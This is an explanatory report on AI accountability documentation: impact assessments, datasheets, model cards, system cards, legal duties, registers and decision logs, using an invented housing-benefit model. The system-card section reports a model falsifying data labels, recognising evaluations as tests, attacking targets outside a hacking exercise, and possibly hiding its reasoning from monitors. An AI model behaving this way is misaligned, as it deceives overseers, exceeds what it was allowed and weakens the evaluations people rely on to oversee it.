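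The peer review is also a rare record of how a department responds to advice. The reviewers recommended experimenting with more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. That is a respectable reason, though it means this advice did not change the system. The assessment may also have come too late to affect the basic design. The department began its visa triage pilots in 2018, according to CTV News, the year before assessments became compulsory.

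To study the applicants' side, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts in September 2025 from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada. The oldest post dated from June 2021. Software grouped the posts by meaning into 42 clusters. Three clusters, containing about 5 per cent of the posts, or roughly 160, were specifically about temporary resident visas. The researchers labelled these posts by hand according to what the writers were trying to do, then merged related labels. For example, they combined "guessing approval thresholds" and "asking how much funds are enough" into a category for inferring hidden criteria.

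They found three gaps between the official account and the applicants' experience:

- **Knowledge.** The reviewers could follow how the model worked, but applicants had to guess what had counted against them. The study takes its title from a post about a friend who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. The friend had declared C$1,500 for the stay, and the refusal letter called the friend's finances insufficient.
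- **Nationality and place.** The official documents describe a single procedure for everyone. Applicants suspected that it worked differently for different people, and asked each other whether a certain passport or an existing American visa would speed things up.
- **Time.** The department described the effects as moderate and reversible. Applicants wrote about job offers that would not wait. One, who was pregnant and due in November, wanted her parents there for the birth, but Canada had already refused them once.

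This is good evidence of what the official documents leave out and of what some applicants worry about. It cannot show whether the assessment changed the system, because Das and colleagues had no earlier version of the system, and no unassessed visa programme, to compare it with. It also cannot show that the system caused the applicants' troubles, because officers issue the refusals and the long waits may come from the number of applications. People who post on Reddit may differ from other applicants. The researchers also looked especially for experiences that the assessment did not cover, so we would expect them to find some.

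Evidence from elsewhere in the department gives some support to the suspicion about nationality. The department published an analysis of how a triage tool for young people's work permits treated different groups, alongside its assessment of the tool. In a social media post quoted by the World Privacy Forum, the immigration lawyer William Tao called the analysis's publication "unheard of in terms of public disclosure". Tao and other lawyers had asked for similar analyses before, with little success. They learned from this one that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the department categorises applicants. Publication can therefore help outsiders even when the system stays the same, though in this case the useful facts came from an extra document, not from the questionnaire.

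### Who decides what counts as an impact?

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) offers a more general explanation for such gaps. It distinguishes harms, which happen to people, from impacts, which the assessment method can record as stand-ins for those harms. The people who write the assessment choose these stand-ins, so an official can complete a form fully and honestly and still miss what hurts people most.

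In the invented city, a household that loses its payment for six weeks might borrow at high interest to cover the rent. Another might find the experience so humiliating that it never claims again. If the form asks only whether the city can restore a wrongly stopped payment, the official can truthfully answer yes without recording either harm. The classroom study fits this argument, since the students' new worries followed the questions on their templates.

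A better form would help the city with harms that officials already know about. But someone has to learn of a harm before they can write a question about it, and claimants are likely to know things about a stopped payment that officials do not. The more common proposal is therefore to have the people affected take part in the assessment.

Data & Society, an American research institute, has been trying this since May 2023. Its *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* lists seven pilot projects. In one, community members look for faults in a chatbot for survivors of gender-based violence. In another, workers collect their own data on pay discrimination by algorithms. In the pilot closest to the housing-benefit case, community organisations help assess a city government's trial of software that detects objects in images. Data & Society does not report what the pilots found, what they cost, or whether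 anyone changed a system because of them. It is plausible that participation uncovers harms that officials miss, but these pilots do not yet provide evidence that it does.

Data & Society's approach requires prolonged engagement with communities, and the time and money this takes could decide whether participation happens at all. Tenants would have to give up evenings for meetings, and the city would have to decide whether to pay them. A department in a hurry may consult professionals instead. The outside groups that Das and colleagues name for the visa system are academics, the federal privacy commissioner's office and immigration lawyers. The lawyers at least hear from applicants, but mostly from those who can afford a lawyer. Participants also need some power over the decision. Even if a tenants' group persuaded the city to record the risk of eviction in its assessment, the city could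 still launch the model unchanged.

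## What do datasheets, model cards and system cards record?

To write its impact assessment, the city has to describe a model it did not build. Unless the company tells it, the city does not know how the company chose the training data or whether it tested the model separately on groups A and B. Datasheets and model cards are standard forms for passing on this information.

### Datasheets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) lists about fifty questions, grouped by the stages of a dataset's life. The table paraphrases one question from each stage, with invented answers for the data behind the city's model.

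| Stage | Question | Answer for the city's model |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did someone create the dataset? | To manage inspectors' workloads, not to predict who is eligible |
| Composition | Is it a sample, and does it represent the whole? | It contains only the claims that inspectors investigated, mostly in group B's neighbourhoods |
| Collection | Did someone observe, report or infer the data, and did anyone check it? | Inspectors recorded who was ineligible; nobody added the results of later appeals |
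| Preprocessing | Did the creators keep the raw data? | No. The company deleted incomplete claims and kept no copy |
| Uses | Are there tasks that people should not use it for? | Estimating how common ineligible claims are in each group |
| Distribution | Do third parties restrict its use? | The tax office forbids sharing its records with outside researchers |
| Maintenance | Will anyone update it, and how will users hear of changes? | There have been no updates since the rent rules changed |

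The answer on composition should worry the city most. Inspectors find more ineligible claims where they look more often, so a model trained on their cases may learn to treat group B's claims as suspicious. The answer on preprocessing means nobody can now check whether the company deleted more of one group's claims than the other's.

Gebru and colleagues want a dataset's creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans, and to answer each group at the relevant stage. The questions are worded to discourage yes-or-no answers. When drafts were tested with product teams at two large American technology companies, the teams tended to skip legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so Gebru and colleagues spread those questions across the stages. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced direct questions about legal compliance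 with factual ones, such as whether people consented to the use of their data.

Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. The dataset's creators may also be unable to find a bias in it. To notice that group B is over-represented, the company would need to know which claimants belong to group B, and privacy rules might prevent it from recording that.

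### Model cards

A model card is meant to be much shorter, at one or two pages. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed nine sections in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* and filled in a sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs.

*Model details* covers who developed the model, its version and type, and where to send questions. *Intended use* lists the tasks and users the developer had in mind, and the uses to avoid. The smile detector suits playful uses such as drawing cartoon smiles on photographs, but not detecting emotions, because the people who labelled its data judged only how the faces looked.

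*Factors* lists whatever might affect the model's accuracy, including the group a person belongs to, the equipment and the surroundings. The developer has to list both the factors that probably matter and those it tested, and explain any difference. For the smile detector, Mitchell and colleagues name race and skin type as factors that may matter, but report results only by gender and age, because no public dataset of smiles had labels for the others.

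*Metrics* gives the error measures the developer chose and the threshold, the score at which the model gives a positive answer. *Evaluation data* and *training data* describe the datasets. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a company may keep its training data confidential, but ask for at least basic details about the groups in it. *Quantitative analyses* contains the test results. *Ethical considerations* covers possible harms and safeguards, and *caveats and recommendations* covers anything else, such as a group missing from the tests.

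The ethics section of a model card comes near the end and is loosely defined. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) suggests that this may be why published cards often have little detail on ethics. This explanation is more plausible because some product teams skipped a separate ethics section in early datasheets.

Filling in a card takes time, and language models can now draft one. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, 2026) used one to write cards for 48 models from the models' files and research papers. Twenty-six cards were entirely correct, and most errors in the others were minor. This was a fairly easy test, because the researchers chose popular models that already had long, detailed cards. The drafts differed most from the human versions in sections that require judgement, such as caveats. Zhang, Li and colleagues (*MetaGAI*,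 2026) compared several language models on a similar task and found a trade-off between filling in more of the card and staying faithful to the source.

Gebru and colleagues have a different objection to automating datasheets. A dataset's creators are supposed to reconsider their choices as they write, and they will not do so if software writes the answers. The same applies to model cards. A language model could copy a test result into the city's card, but it could not supply a result for group B if nobody had run the test.

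### Why report results for each group?

Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to publish separate results for each group because overall accuracy had concealed serious failures. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. She and others later showed that such systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women. The developers could have found this before release by testing each group separately.

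"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also recommends reporting results for combinations of groups, and uses a 1976 lawsuit to explain why. Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges rejected the claim because the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men, so Black women got neither kind of job.

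The choice of measure matters too. When the smile detector reported a smile, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. It was also more likely to miss a real smile among men as a whole. Which error is worse depends on how the model is used and whom you ask. The city may care most about ineligible claims that the model misses, while claimants care about being flagged by mistake. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting all the main error rates and explaining which ones the developer tried to reduce.

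### A model card for the city

A short card for the invented model might read as follows.

| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model details | Claim-scoring model, version 2, from an outside company. Questions go to the city's benefits office |
| Intended use | Choosing housing benefit claims for an officer to check. Not for stopping payments automatically |
| Factors | Groups A and B. Age, disability and household type may matter, but nobody has tested them |
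| Metrics | Share of claims flagged and share of flags that are correct. The model flags the highest-scoring 5 per cent of claims |
| Evaluation data | One year of the city's claims |
| Training data | Past claims that inspectors investigated, mostly in group B's neighbourhoods |
| Quantitative analyses | See the next table |
| Ethical considerations | A mistaken flag can lead to a stopped payment, rent arrears and eviction |
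| Caveats and recommendations | Nobody checked the 38,000 claims without a flag, so the number of ineligible claims missed is unknown. Test again after every update |

| | Claims | Flags | Correct flags | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 30,000 | 1,200 | 480 | 40% |
| **Group B** | 10,000 | 800 | 120 | 15% |
| **All claims** | 40,000 | 2,000 | 600 | 30% |

If the card gave only the bottom row, an officer would expect three in ten flagged claimants in either group to be ineligible, but in group B only one or two in ten are. Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap, because with this many flags the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 37 to 43 per cent for group A and about 12.5 to 17.5 per cent for group B.

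The average also depends on who is in the test. The 30 per cent comes from a year in which group B received 40 per cent of the flags. Suppose the company had tested the model in a town where group B received only 5 per cent of the flags, and the model was as accurate for each group as in the city. Almost 39 per cent of all flags in the test would have been correct. The city could then have bought the model expecting that figure and got 30 per cent, even though the company had reported its result honestly.

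Even the results for groups A and B could hide a problem. Suppose lone parents received 500 of the flags and 175 of those, or 35 per cent, were correct, which is better than the average. Those 175 could be made up of 165 correct flags out of 300 in group A and 10 out of 200 in group B. Only 5 per cent of flags for lone parents in group B would then be correct, and neither a table by group nor a table by household type would show it. The city cannot test every combination, because the numbers soon become too small to be reliable, so someone has to decide which ones to check.

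Mitchell and colleagues list the people a model affects among the card's possible readers, and hope they can use it to seek a remedy. A claimant in group B could cite the 15 per cent figure when asking the city to look again. But the figure describes 800 flags, and the claimant's may be one of the 120 correct ones. The card does not contain the claimant's score or the data behind it, so the claimant cannot learn from it that the landlord's rent figure was out of date.

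The model card also covers only the model, not the officer who reviews its flags. The model flagged 600 ineligible claims and, by mistake, 1,400 eligible ones. The officer stopped payment on all 600 ineligible claims and 400 of the eligible ones, and cleared the other 1,000. So 70 per cent of the flags were wrong, compared with 40 per cent of the stopped payments. A claimant whose payment has stopped needs the second figure, preferably for their own group, but a model card has no place for it.

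### System cards for general-purpose models

The city's model has one task, so its developer can identify the people it affects and test it on them. A general-purpose model may write software for one user and answer medical questions for another. Zhang and colleagues describe how documentation for such models has grown from model cards into longer system cards.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, has nearly a hundred figures. It reports how often the model refuses dangerous requests, gets facts wrong or exceeds its instructions, and how much it could help someone develop a biological weapon or break into computers. It also describes the safeguards around the model and logs later changes. On 22 September, for example, OpenAI corrected the health scores because it had set up the tests wrongly.

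The card has much less on how OpenAI made the model. Its one sentence on the training data mentions "diverse datasets" that OpenAI filtered, partly to reduce personal information, and answers almost none of the questions on a datasheet. The section on safeguards is a public summary of an internal report, and OpenAI leaves out details that could help attackers. The card reports separate tests for users under 18, but it gives the main health scores for four versions of a test, not for different groups of patients. A city that wanted to use Astra to read housing claims would still have to run its own test on groups A and B.

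OpenAI designed and ran most of the tests and decided which scores would cause concern. For three new biology tests, it set provisional thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra did not reach any of them. OpenAI also decides when to drop a test, sometimes for good reasons. It retired one biology test partly because early versions of the model had inferred, from a label in the test software, that each question had exactly one right answer. But changes like this make it harder for buyers to compare models, which Mitchell and colleagues had hoped cards would help them do. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones.

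Outside testers also contributed, though some had little time. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had three days. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. But Astra's written reasoning identified the situation as a test in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on the setting. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of how the model would behave in general.

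OpenAI published that conclusion, along with other unwelcome results. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which it could apparently reach the internet. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. OpenAI also reports that misbehaviour has become harder to detect by reading Astra's reasoning. A company that only wanted to advertise would probably have left these findings out. Publishing them also gives outsiders specific claims to dispute. *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes several of OpenAI's conclusions, including the claim that Astra cannot hide its reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

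Anthropic takes a similar approach in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It calls them its strongest models so far for cybersecurity, based on its own tests, and refers readers to a risk report published only in redacted form. Both companies report results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two tests of hacking ability, so readers can make some comparison. They need to be careful with ExploitBench, because OpenAI has slightly changed how it scores the test since its previous card.

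No common standard governs how much a system card should contain. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi contrasted Google's brief overview for Gemini 3 Pro with Anthropic's 150-page card for Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025. Both companies mentioned tests without giving the results.

### What the law requires

Developers first wrote these documents voluntarily, but European and Californian law now requires some of the same information.

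Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to prepare technical documentation before selling it. Annex IV lists the contents and uses the word "datasheets". The developer must describe where the training data came from and how it selected, labelled and cleaned the data. It must also state the system's accuracy, both overall and for the specific groups on which the deployer will use it. For the city's model, this means reporting the group figures of 40 and 15 per cent alongside the overall 30 per cent. The documentation duty will apply from December 2027, like the Act's other duties for standalone high-risk systems.

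The developer must keep the documentation for ten years and show it to the authorities if they ask, but does not have to publish it or give it to the city. The city receives instructions for use under Article 13. These must include the system's performance for particular groups "when appropriate". A city would do well to have its contract require the results for each group, in case the developer interprets "when appropriate" narrowly.

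Article 53 has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, although they have until August 2027 for models already on the market. They must document how they trained and tested the model, and give companies that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Most developers of free, open-source models are exempt from both duties. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a form for this documentation. It covers the model's design, intended uses, training process, data, computing power and energy use. Each item is marked for the European Commission's AI Office, national authorities or the companies that build on the model. The authorities receive their parts only on request. The code encourages developers to consider publishing some of the information.

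The developer must publish a summary of the training data, using the AI Office's template. The summary has to name the main public datasets and describe other sources, such as licensed material, users' data and AI-generated text. For data collected from the web, a large developer must list the top 10 per cent of domains by the amount of content it took. This gives much more detail than OpenAI's one sentence, but a reader still cannot find out whether a particular web page or person is in the data.

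California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers the most powerful AI models, defined by the computing power used to train them. Developers releasing such a model must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, explain how far outside evaluators took part, and publish a general framework for managing such risks. A system card can serve as the transparency report if it contains the required information. Developers may remove trade secrets and details that would threaten security.

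| Document | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation for high-risk systems (EU) | Authorities, on request |
| Instructions for use of high-risk systems (EU) | The deployer |
| Documentation form for general-purpose models (EU) | Authorities on request; companies that build on the model receive some parts |
| Summary of training data (EU) | The public |
| Transparency report and risk framework (California) | The public, with redactions |
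| Summaries of catastrophic risks from a large developer's internal use of its models (California) | The state's Office of Emergency Services |

SB 53 would not help the claimant. The city's model is far too small for the law to apply, and the law defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The EU's technical documentation would contain the most useful figures, but it goes to the authorities.

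### The AI bill of materials

Datasheets and cards are written for people to read, which makes it hard to search thousands of them for one faulty component. An AI bill of materials lists a system's parts in a format that software can read. Manufacturers have long kept parts lists for physical products. The United States National Telecommunications and Information Administration formalised the software bill of materials in 2018, according to *TAIBOM* (2025). This list records where each component came from, what other components it needs and any known security flaws.

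A model's behaviour also depends on its training, so an AI bill of materials adds the model's architecture, training settings and datasets, as *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) explains. If a supplier found errors in one version of a rent register, the city could search its lists for every model trained on that version. The city would still need the datasheet to judge whether the register was a fair source of data about group B, because the lists don't record that.

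*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) reports that two formats for software bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX, are already in wide use. Both now have fields for AI, and those in SPDX include compliance with laws such as the AI Act. But few developers have adopted AI bills of materials. *AIBoMGen* (2026) attributes this to immature tools, the manual work of keeping lists up to date, and sometimes incompatible formats. It also cites a survey in which only about half the respondents were familiar with software bills of materials.

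## How complete is published documentation, and does it change behaviour?

A model card can only help the city if the company fills it in. Researchers have mostly studied how often developers do so on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model for others to download and reuse. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 74,970 models that were on the site on 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (43 per cent) had a model card, although these models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads.

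The cards explained how developers had trained a model far more often than where it might fail:

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Even when a card included test results, it usually gave them only for the test set as a whole, which would hide a gap like the one between groups A and B.

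Limitations sections were also becoming less common. Environmental impact sections were becoming more common, largely because some tools that build models also write part of the model card. About 85 per cent of these sections contained standard text from such tools.

### Has documentation improved since 2022?

More recent studies give conflicting impressions. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, checked 100 Hugging Face cards for 11 topics. More than 90 per cent covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. About 65 per cent mentioned safety tests and about 60 per cent mentioned bias, though often superficially.

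These figures are much higher than those from 2022, but they do not show that developers have improved. A hundred cards is a small sample, and the methods differed. Mamirov and colleagues looked for topics anywhere in a card, whereas Liang and colleagues used keywords to find whole sections. Keywords can easily miss sections because developers name them differently. The 100 cards had 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information.

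*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), a much larger study, found less complete documentation. It started with 2.9 million Hugging Face models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. An existing tool converted whatever each developer had published into an AI bill of materials and scored the result out of 100. The average score was 54.3 and the highest was 68.7. These scores overstate completeness, because every file received 20 points for basic fields such as its format and serial number.

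Only 16.7 per cent of the files recorded any technical limitations, 9.8 per cent had a safety assessment and 39 per cent named a dataset. When developers had linked to a research paper and named their data, 49 per cent of their files recorded limitations, compared with 7 per cent when they had done neither.

The 16.7 per cent figure for limitations is close to the 17.4 per cent from 2022, but the two are not directly comparable, because the earlier figure is a share of model cards and the later one is a share of popular models, some of which may have no card. The tool may also have missed information, as Erfan and colleagues acknowledge. It found an intended use in none of the 97,940 files. That is hard to believe, because *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) reports a section on intended use in 52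 per cent of 378 cards from July 2022. The true share of models with documented limitations is therefore probably higher than 16.7 per cent, but there is no evidence here that most developers now document them.

### How open are the largest developers?

Most models on Hugging Face come from individuals and small teams, whereas the Foundation Model Transparency Index covers large companies. Its researchers choose 100 kinds of information that a company could disclose about its main model, such as where it got the training data or how many people use the model, and award a point for each one the company discloses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

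| Edition | Companies | Where the information came from | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Material that was already public | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports that companies wrote for the index | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Companies' reports for seven; the researchers' own searches for six | 40 |

Changes in method partly explain both the rise and the fall. In 2024, companies could earn points by publishing new facts in their reports to the index, and they did so for an average of 16.6 of the 100 items. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced many of the items and made several others harder to meet. It also added companies that disclose little, including xAI and Midjourney, which each scored 14.

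Some companies also disclosed less than before. In 2024, AI21 Labs revealed how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but it did not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. Harder questions are unlikely to explain all of these drops, since Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost six points or fewer under the same rules.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, so a company can evidently disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five scored companies that belong to an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. This matters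 because a model can do well on a test if its training data included the answers.

A company's score also depends heavily on what the researchers ask. Mamirov and colleagues had language models search the web for documentation of 50 AI models and judge how complete it was. xAI scored about 80 per cent, among the highest of any company, in the same month that it came joint last in the transparency index. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45 per cent of the marks for information about safety tests and serious risks and only 15 per cent for information about data, so a buyer would learn little about training data from xAI's score. In the transparency index, 34 of the 100 items concern the data, labour and computing power used to build the model, which are among the subjects companies are most secretive about.

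### Why a complete card may still be wrong

All these studies count what developers have written down, but none tests whether it is true, and much of it is uninformative. In the study by Erfan and colleagues, nearly every file had a description of the model, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions (0.2 per cent) contained more than placeholder text. Oreamuno and colleagues found that about 30 per cent of the cards they sampled had a heading for intended use or training data with nothing under it. In 22 per cent, the section on model details contained something other than model details.

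Developers also copy from each other. In *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) found so many identical passages on ethics across projects that they had to group the duplicates before analysing the rest. They then read 265 documents and found that most described risks only briefly. Few suggested how to reduce them, and the suggestions were rarely specific enough to follow. A passage that suits one model may be irrelevant to another, but both models count as documented if researchers only count completed sections.

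Suppose the company selling the city its model wrote under "limitations" that "accuracy may vary between groups". This is true and would count as a completed section, but it would not help the city much. If the company instead wrote that 40 per cent of flags are correct in both groups, its card would look more complete because it gave a specific result, but the figure would be false. The city could discover this only by checking the flags in group B against what officers later found.

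Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, read 662 Hugging Face discussions about 38 popular models and found that some users could not reproduce developers' published test results. The published results may still be correct, because users may have set up the tests differently. It would be much easier to check this if developers fully documented their tests.

### Do better model cards change what people do?

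Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment, which is still unusual in this field. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each to write. The team then compared each model's weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after adding the card.

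Downloads might have changed anyway, so they randomly selected 92 similar models with no card or a very short one as controls. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in the models that received cards and subtracts the change in the controls over the same period. Their equation was:

*Y* = β₀ + β₁ × (received a card) + β₂ × (after the upload) + β₃ × (received a card and after the upload)

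*Y* is a model's weekly downloads divided by its own average before the upload, which prevents the most popular models from dominating the result. Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. β₀ is the controls' starting level, β₁ is any difference between the two groups at the start, and β₂ is the change in the controls. β₃ is the extra change in the models that received cards, which is the estimated effect of a card.

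They added the cards in two batches, a week apart, with different results:

| | Models that received cards | Change in their downloads | Change in the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First batch** (week of 7 November 2022) | 26 | +2.2% (95% confidence interval −1.5 to 5.9) | +2.4% (0.5 to 4.4) |
| **Second batch** (week of 14 November 2022) | 16 | +29.0% (10.6 to 47.5) | No significant change |

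In the first batch, the estimated effect is −0.2 percentage points (2.2 minus 2.4), which is effectively zero. In the second batch, the models with new cards gained significantly more downloads than the controls (p = 0.01).

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, and a holiday should affect the controls as well. The second batch had only 16 models, so a few that happened to become popular that month could account for much of the increase. Liang and colleagues call for larger randomised studies, and until someone runs one, it is uncertain whether a better card increases downloads at all.

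Even a clear increase in downloads would not show that people used the models more responsibly. A card might attract downloads just by explaining how to install the model, while a good limitations section should put some people off. If officials in another city read that only 15 per cent of the model's flags in group B were correct and decided not to use it, the card would have worked as intended, but the model would have one fewer download. To measure responsible use, researchers would have to follow people after they read a card to see whether they avoided unsuitable uses or ran extra tests.

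### Do datasheets help engineers notice problems?

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, came closer to this by watching engineers work. Boyd gave 23 people who worked with machine learning or were studying it an imaginary project, in which a chain of jewellery shops wanted software to detect faces in its security footage, and later to recognise repeat offenders and predict suspicious behaviour. The participants received 171 photographs as a sample of the training data. Boyd had chosen the photographs so that about 71 per cent appeared to show men and 89 per cent white people.

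Boyd randomly gave 11 of the participants a datasheet as well. According to the datasheet, the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and the people in them had not necessarily consented. Everyone had about 25 minutes to plan how they would use the data, thinking aloud. Boyd then interviewed them, asking general questions about their plan first and about ethical or legal problems only at the end.

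| First mention of an ethical problem | With a datasheet (11) | Without (12) |
|---|---|---|
| While working, without a prompt | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The only participant who never mentioned a problem was also the only one who had a datasheet and did not read it. These results are encouraging, but the groups were small. Even if datasheets had no effect, a difference at least as large as seven out of 11 against four out of 12 would arise by chance in about one experiment in five.

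The participants' comments give some further support. Four of the seven first raised a problem while they were reading the datasheet. Another participant with a datasheet began by joking about the risks of face detection and skipping the parts on confidentiality. This participant then reached the question of whether anyone had analysed the project's effects on the people in the photographs, read that nobody had, and said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". Some of the useful passages were purely technical. Two participants started to worry about bias when they read how the photographs had been selected.

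The experiment provides much less evidence about whether noticing a problem leads to action. Few participants decided what to do about a problem until Boyd asked them. Four suggested finding a different dataset, and all four had a datasheet, but the one participant who considered stopping the project did not have one. Some of the proposed remedies were poor. Two people thought of darkening photographs of white people to make the data look more diverse, and one of them looked for ways to do it. Nobody had to persuade a manager or miss a deadline, so we do not know how many participants would have acted on their good intentions in a real company.

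All 12 participants without a datasheet named a problem by the end of the interview, three of them in answer to questions that did not mention ethics. Many engineers may already know about these problems but not think that raising them is part of the task. If so, a colleague who asked the right question at the right time might achieve as much as a datasheet, but the experiment did not compare the two. It also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when people were probably more alert than usual to race and policing.

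### What do people who reuse models need?

One survey helps to explain why documentation is often poor. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, questioned 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who build software with other people's models. Only 22 per cent of the publishers said they fully document more than four-fifths of their models. About 65 per cent said lack of time often or always prevents them from doing so, and nearly 40 per cent said the same of technical complexity. Few blamed commercial secrecy. The reasons may differ at the large companies in the transparency index, which have more staff to write documentation and more secrets to protect.

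When Ajibode and colleagues asked people to choose the three biggest risks of reusing a model, 32 per cent of those who reuse models chose unclear or incomplete documentation, compared with 18 per cent of those who publish them. The most common choice among those who reuse models, at 42 per cent, was that a model might not perform as well as its developer claims.

People who publish models and people who reuse them also disagree about where information belongs. Their answers differed significantly for 16 of the 20 kinds of information in the survey. For example, 67.5 per cent of publishers put the training settings in the README, the introductory text file that comes with a model, while 42 per cent of reusers look for them in a separate configuration file. Some of the disagreement may only be about names. Most publishers put test results in the README and reusers most often expect them in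 the model card, but on Hugging Face these are normally the same file.

When people cannot find the information they need, they search other websites, ask other users or test the model themselves. If that fails, they often choose a different model. One respondent avoids using a model in anything close to a finished product if important questions remain unanswered. These are people's own accounts, and only about one in twenty of the model users invited to take part replied. Still, they suggest that documentation affects which model people choose, at least when they have plenty of alternatives.

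The city is in a weaker position because, once it has signed a contract, it cannot easily switch to another model if a section of the current model's card is empty.

### Public registers

Few claimants would know which model the city uses, let alone look for its card. A public register is meant to document such models for them. In the United Kingdom, central government departments have had to publish records of certain algorithmic tools since February 2024. Each record opens with a short plain-language summary of what the tool does and why the department uses it. The rest covers who is responsible, how the tool contributes to decisions, what the staff do, what data it uses and what risks the department has identified. Claimants could learn from a similar entry for the city's model that it selects claims for an officer to check, but not whether it had flagged their own.

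Many government AI systems have been missing from public registers. The British register had 33 records in January 2025. More than a year earlier, 87 public bodies had told the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, that they had 74 uses of AI in operation between them. The Netherlands has had a national register since December 2022. When the Netherlands Court of Audit asked central government organisations about their AI in 2024, they reported 433 systems, including experiments, and only 5 per cent were on the register.

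The United States requires federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, and these are much longer. In 2023, 20 agencies listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, and the government-wide inventory for 2024 had more than 1,700. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found missing or incorrect information in 15 of the 20 inventories from 2023.

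As in Canada, these figures do not give a compliance rate, because the totals include experiments and systems that may be exempt. The auditors found the gaps by asking agencies what they used and comparing the answers with what the agencies had published. A claimant who finds nothing in a register cannot make that comparison, and so cannot tell whether the city has no model or has one that it did not list.

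## How can a log show what happened in a decision?

Registers and model cards describe a model in general. When the city stops a claimant's payment, the claimant, an auditor or a tribunal may need to know what happened to that claim, and they depend on the records the city kept at the time. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists a lack of effective logging among the main obstacles to auditing AI systems.

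### One entry in the city's log

The table shows an invented log entry for the claimant in group B whose rent did not match the landlord's figure. For each field, the last column gives a question that nobody could answer if the city had left that field out.

| Field | Entry | Question that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 20417 | Which decision does the record describe? |
| Inputs as they were that day | Rent on the claim: 780 a month. Landlord's figure: 700, dated January 2025. Two moves in a year | Did the model use wrong or outdated facts? |
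| Model version | 2 | Which model should a reviewer test? |
| Version of the benefit rules | April 2025 | Did the officer apply the rules in force? |
| Score | 0.83 | Does the model give the same result again? |
| Threshold | 0.81 | Why did this score lead to a flag? |
| What the officer saw | The score and the words "rent mismatch", but not the date of the landlord's figure | Could the officer have noticed the mistake? |
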